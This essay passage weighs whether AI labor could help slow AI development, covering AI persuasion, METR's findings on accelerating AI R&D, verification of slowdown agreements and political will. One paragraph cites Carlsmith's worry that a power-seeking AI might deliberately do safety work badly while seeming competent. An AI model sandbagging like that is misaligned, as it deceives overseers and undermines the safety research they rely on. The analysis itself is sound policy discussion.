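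Slowing AI would affect almost everyone, so people have a strong claim to make up their own minds about it. AI persuasion can interfere with that even when nobody intends to deceive. Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims changed people's minds about as well as accurate ones, and that participants were bad at noticing made-up claims. Advocates could therefore use AI to win an argument about AI risk by overwhelming people with claims, some of them false, which is one of the dangers they warn about.

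There is also a practical risk that a safety movement many people already distrust would lose more from being caught using AI to persuade people than it gained from the conversations. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested how people in the US and Britain judge political outreach that uses AI. It reports that they judged outreach more harshly both for using AI and for trying to persuade.

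These objections don't rule out every use. An AI system can answer a legislator's questions, give the best arguments on both sides and show its sources. Some models in the Hackenburg study were more accurate than the human persuaders, so they could leave voters better informed than ordinary campaigning would. Disclosing the use of AI may not reduce a message's effect much, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labeling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

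The worry about who controls the AI systems is harder to answer. Chen and colleagues found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. If a campaign to slow AI relied on Claude, it would depend on a company that a slowdown might help or hurt. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that developers could tilt public debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The systems themselves could also be a problem. Carlsmith worries that a power-seeking AI system might deliberately do safety work badly while doing other work well, and that people might not notice.

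Carlsmith lists military enforcement as a possible use of AI, but calls it one of the scariest. He also fears that an international slowdown could concentrate power by merging AI development into one project or relying on one dominant country. Plan A tries to avoid that concentration by having each country regulate its own companies while the others check that it does. This seems much easier to defend than having a single government use AI to police the others.

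Support may not last, either, if people aren't really convinced. Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years and that the last big nuclear treaty between the US and Russia expired in 2026. An agreement to slow AI would face similar pressure, and leaders whom an AI system had talked into signing it might be quick to leave.

### The same labor on the other side

AI companies are already using AI labor to go faster. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes METR's October 2026 study of Anthropic. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide interval of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It thought AI had probably caused most of the acceleration, and it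 saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

The public can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about what the evidence meant. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

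Suppose the step from today's models to truly dangerous ones would have taken 12 months at the old pace. At twice that pace it takes six, so advocates would have to gain six months to get back to where they started. Leads also halve, so a rival that needed three months to catch up now needs six weeks, and the leader can't stop for longer than that without losing its place.

But researchers can also do more safety research in a month if AI systems help. In the plan, Chan hoped for systems that could double or triple research productivity. If safety research becomes three times as fast, researchers can do as much in the remaining six months as they could previously do in 18, even without any delay. If it becomes only 50% faster, they can do nine months' worth, and advocates would need two more months to make up the difference. In either case, each month of delay allows more research than it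 would have in 2023.

Delaying superintelligence would also delay the cures for diseases and the protection from other disasters that a safe version might bring. Using rough figures for the yearly risk of death and of a catastrophe unrelated to AI, Carlsmith calculates that a delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year. He expects that to be easy for the first few years, and useful AI labor would make it easier.

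It isn't clear that AI will speed up safety research as much as capability research. A computer can check answers in programming and mathematics, but it's much harder to check whether a new research direction is promising or whether a model is hiding something. METR found that models still designed useless evaluations, which suggests that safety work could fall behind. Kinniment and colleagues warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, which makes it harder to know when to stop.

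In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predicts that people who use AI systems to work on alignment will probably converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer may be to back off from superintelligence altogether, and that people are unlikely to listen to it. If he is right, extra months of AI-assisted research could make people more confident without making anyone safer. He still sees some hope in Plan A because it might produce evidence that convinces leaders to stop completely.

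Opponents of delay can buy AI labor too, and the companies building the best models can use them before anyone else. When both sides use AI to campaign, their efforts can cancel out. This is less of a problem for verification because lobbying doesn't stop a monitoring device from working, although cheats would also use AI to attack the device. Verification is therefore a better use of limited AI labor than campaigning, unless advocates can count on having far more of that labor than their opponents.

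### What was missing from 2022 to 2025

The record from 2022 to 2025 supports two conclusions about using AI labor to gain time. One is that the main obstacle was a lack of political will. The companies, senators and governor who had a chance to slow AI chose not to. Attitudes changed in 2026 after AI agents broke into real companies. OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some training without waiting for a treaty, a new regulator or a monitoring device. If that is right, better analysis from AI systems would mostly have gone to people who had already decided not to act.

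The earlier efforts also had too few people and too little proof. A few hundred people were trying to influence an industry and several governments while also doing technical research. The pause letter included no way to verify a pause, and tests of dangerous abilities had ambiguous results. The best models in March 2025 could complete tasks that took people about 50 minutes, so nobody could have properly tried using AI systems to gain time before then. The failures of that period are therefore weak evidence that it wouldn't work now.

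The two explanations also overlap. Carlsmith points out that people are less likely to set up an agreement if they can foresee that it will fail. Some of what looked like a lack of will may have been a reasonable belief that rivals would cheat. AI systems could weaken that belief by making cheating easier to detect.

Political will still explains more of what happened than the missing mechanisms do, because the pauses of 2026 began without them. But those pauses lasted only weeks, and each company paused on its own. To pause for a year or more, the leading companies would need their rivals to pause too, and a way to verify it. AI labor might therefore be much more useful for lengthening a slowdown than for starting one.

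Developers can start building verification tools before governments agree to use them. Mowshowitz quotes Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on Plan A, as saying that verification and strong transparency would help a lot even if governments carried out the rest of the plan badly. If reliable tools exist in a few years and the US and China still won't negotiate, it will be much harder to blame their refusal on a lack of labor or proof.
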